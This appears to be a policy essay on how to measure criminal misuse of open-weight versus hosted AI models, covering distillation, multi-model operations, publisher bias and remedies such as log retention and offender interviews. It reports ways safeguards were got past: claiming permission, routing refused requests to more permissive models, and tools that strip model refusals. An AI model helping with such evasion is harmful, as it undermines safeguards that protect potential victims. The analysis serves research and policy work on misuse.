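People who think open weights add little risk can cite good evidence that many attackers don't need downloadable weights. Cisco Talos found that safeguards gave little protection and that hackers often got past them simply by claiming to have permission. According to Geller, CrowdStrike concluded that the main limit on attackers' campaigns is how much model use they can afford, not the difficulty of building the software. Of the criminal AI services ThreatDown examined, most that delivered anything depended on mainstream providers. The evidence that hardly any attackers need downloadable weights is weaker, partly because surveys of sellers miss anyone who runs a free model at home.

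In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) acknowledge that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warn against treating this as evidence of safety. Developers cannot recall weights once they are released, so by the time clear evidence appears it may be too late to act. This is a reasonable argument for caution before a release, but it does not show that hidden incidents exist. If someone attributes every lack of evidence to poor visibility, no evidence could count against their claim that such incidents are happening.

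People who think the risk is low could show it only with results from places where local use would be visible. For example, police could examine a random sample of computers seized in fraud cases and find hardly any local models connected to the crimes. Providers could also trace banned users and find that most carried on through other hosted services.

Those who attribute the small number of known cases to poor visibility should say what traces hidden misuse would leave, then look for them. These might include many seized computers holding both a model stripped of its safeguards and criminal material it produced, or extortion letters that were clearly written by AI but match nothing in any major provider's logs. Both sides could be partly right, since few incidents may have required downloadable weights so far, and investigators may have missed most of those that did.

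### Several models in one operation

Counting incidents by model assumes that each incident involved only one model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the actors the company disrupted increasingly appeared to use several. In one influence operation, probably Russian, the operators used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed meant for other companies' video models.

The dating-app operation that Anthropic disrupted used three models for different tasks. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages as invented people. A small model from another provider suggested replies for real people whom the operators paid to make the apps look authentic, and a third model made profile pictures. If investigators found that the operators needed downloadable weights for one of these models, they would still have to work out how much of the deception would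 have continued without that model.

Mixed use can also make a provider's logs misleading. The operator of the life-science platform changed its software so that requests Claude would refuse went to more permissive models instead. Claude's logs would then contain mostly harmless-looking work, and an investigator who saw only those logs might conclude that a safeguarded API had been enough. But the most important step could have happened on another company's server or on a local copy of a model.

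### Open-weight models trained on closed ones

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories of doing it covertly with Claude. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, and says Alibaba used them to improve recent versions of Qwen. It also says that Z.AI tried to copy the hacking abilities of leading American models before releasing GLM-5.3, and turned to less protected ones after Claude Fable's safeguards hindered it.

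If this is right, a crime committed with a local copy of GLM-5.3 might have depended on a closed model as well. The attacker could have needed GLM-5.3's weights, but without API access to the closed model, Z.AI might have produced a model too weak for the crime. Anthropic reports that distillation can pass on dangerous abilities even when the copied answers contain little about dangerous subjects, and that it does not pass on Claude's safeguards. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its figures do not show how much of GLM-5.3's hacking ability came from distillation.

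Anthropic also found that some of these companies had passed their customers' requests to Claude. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. DeepSeek did the same to selected users of programming tools. Criminals also do the reverse, and one group claimed to sell discounted access to Claude while secretly using a different model.

A request sent to a developer's own API is therefore weaker evidence of which model answered than it used to be. If an attacker's files name Kimi but Claude wrote the answers, a replay on Kimi's downloaded weights may fail to reproduce them, and the investigator may wrongly blame missing context. In the Unit 42 case, nothing suggests that DeepSeek relayed the hacker's requests to another model. If it had, the model's name in the record would be wrong, but the verdict "weights not used" would still be correct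 because the requests went to a server.

### What publishers leave out

Developers choose which incidents to publish. Anthropic's report shows the company catching criminals and supports its argument for data retention and for programmes that give only vetted users access to sensitive abilities. Only a company that controls access to its models can run such programmes. This is a reason not to treat the published cases as a representative sample, though it doesn't make them false. Developers of open-weight models have no logs of local use to publish and little commercial reason to look for misuse.

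Security companies sell protection against attacks, so they have a reason to publicize striking ones. They do not always name the AI models used. The summary of CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) lists the attackers' tools as ARTEX, which is software for testing a network's defences, "along with DeepSeek and another commercial LLM". Anyone counting incidents from such summaries would count this one only for DeepSeek. If publishers name Chinese open-weight models more readily than American closed ones, the totals will exaggerate the role of open weights.

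Governments probably hold the best evidence of local use, because police can seize computers. But prosecutors usually keep that evidence private until a trial, and if the defendant pleads guilty, the technical details may never come out. Intelligence agencies also have reason to hide how they found an attacker. A government that wants to restrict open weights, or to promote its own country's models, may be tempted to publish the incidents that suit its policy. The American government did this when it chose which successes of its telephone records programme to publicise.

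### Possible remedies

Most remedies would reveal more about hosted use than about local copies.

| Remedy | What it could reveal | Main cost or objection |
|---|---|---|
| Longer log retention by providers | Which model answered, and what the actor asked | Exposes the private conversations of people who did nothing wrong |
| Records kept by companies that host open-weight models | Whether a case involved a host, and whether the host had altered the model | Small hosts would have to pay for it, and some customers would move abroad |
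| Shared case files | Duplicates, detection rates and the quality of the evidence | Could harm victims or prosecutions if the files leak |
| Durable watermarks | Which model or service produced a text or picture | Could help to identify anonymous writers |
| Interviews with convicted offenders | Which alternatives they knew about, tried or rejected | Offenders may lie, and all of them were caught |

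**Log retention** is the remedy Anthropic argues for most directly, because it can't see misuse on services that keep no content. But its own report shows how sensitive that content can be. The requests DeepSeek passed on included working passwords for a Russian government database, and those from Moonshot included footage a user had gathered to track one person in Chengdu. A larger store of such material would also attract thieves and governments.

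Courts have taken similar objections seriously. In 2014 the EU's highest court struck down a law that made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for up to two years, partly because it covered people with no connection to serious crime. Those records did not even include what people had said. A narrower rule might require providers to keep the time, account and model version of every request, but the content only when a filter had flagged it. Investigators could then establish the access route in most hosted cases, but they would often be unable to run a replay test because the content of requests that got past the filters would not have been kept.

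A host could also store a fingerprint of each answer instead of the text. Police with one of the clinic's extortion letters could then ask the host whether it had produced the letter. An exact fingerprint, such as a hash, would no longer match if the extortionist had changed a single word. A fingerprint that tolerated small changes would reveal more about all users' conversations.

If providers kept more records, they would detect more hosted misuse, but local misuse would be no easier to detect, so the count of incidents would skew further towards hosted models. It could also push careful actors towards local copies. But if every large provider kept good records, a text that matched none of them would be better evidence that its author had used a local copy or an obscure host.

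Hosts of open-weight models could fill a particularly damaging gap in the evidence by recording which version they served, whether anyone had altered it and which customer used it. Investigators could then tell more often whether the actor in an incident involving an open-weight model had downloaded it. But some hosts treat the lack of records as a selling point, as Abliteration does by promising not to store requests, so a rule requiring records in one country would probably move some customers to hosts in another. Some legitimate customers, such as security researchers, would also not want hosts to keep a permanent list of the weaknesses they were studying.

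Shared case files would help investigators estimate how many incidents they miss. Suppose police list 60 incidents of local use from seized computers, security researchers independently list 20 from exposed servers, and 5 incidents appear on both lists. The police have found a quarter of the researchers' incidents. If they also found a quarter of all incidents, the total is about 240. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

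The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Careless actors are probably more likely to be on both, which would make the estimate too low. Even so, a minimum would be more useful than the current guesswork. The files would need to record how the model was accessed and state clearly what is unknown. They could be shared only with vetted researchers, with victims' names removed.

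Watermarks would help least when someone used downloaded weights, the most important case here, because people with the weights can switch off or damage the known kinds of watermark. Even a watermark that survived alteration would identify only the model, not how the person accessed it. A watermark that identified the individual customer would show that the output came from a hosted service, but it would also let a government trace an anonymous pamphlet to a dissident.

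Some developers' objections go beyond privacy. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular program for removing models' refusals, told Michigan Public that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, creating a "stifling intellectual climate". People who share that view would see a requirement to monitor local copies as defeating the main reason for having them. Monitoring would also require software on private computers to track what their owners ask, and criminals would be the first to remove it.

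Of these remedies, only **interviews with offenders** address the counterfactual directly. An interviewer could ask the clinic's extortionist which services came to mind first, what happened when those services refused, and what the extortionist would have done if the local copy had stopped working. The answers might be self-serving, since a defendant could gain from claiming that the crime was easy to commit with any tool. Interviewers should ask about specific events before hypothetical ones and check the answers against data from the seized computer.

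Criminologists know that offenders who were caught may not represent those who weren't. For a study published in 1994, Richard Wright and Scott Decker interviewed 105 active burglars in St Louis, whom they found through street contacts rather than prisons. Finding active hackers who would talk honestly about their tools would be harder, and the police might demand the recordings. Prison interviews are more practical. If 30 convicted offenders who had used local copies gave believable accounts and none had needed a local copy, the 10% limit would apply to people like them, but not to offenders the police never found.
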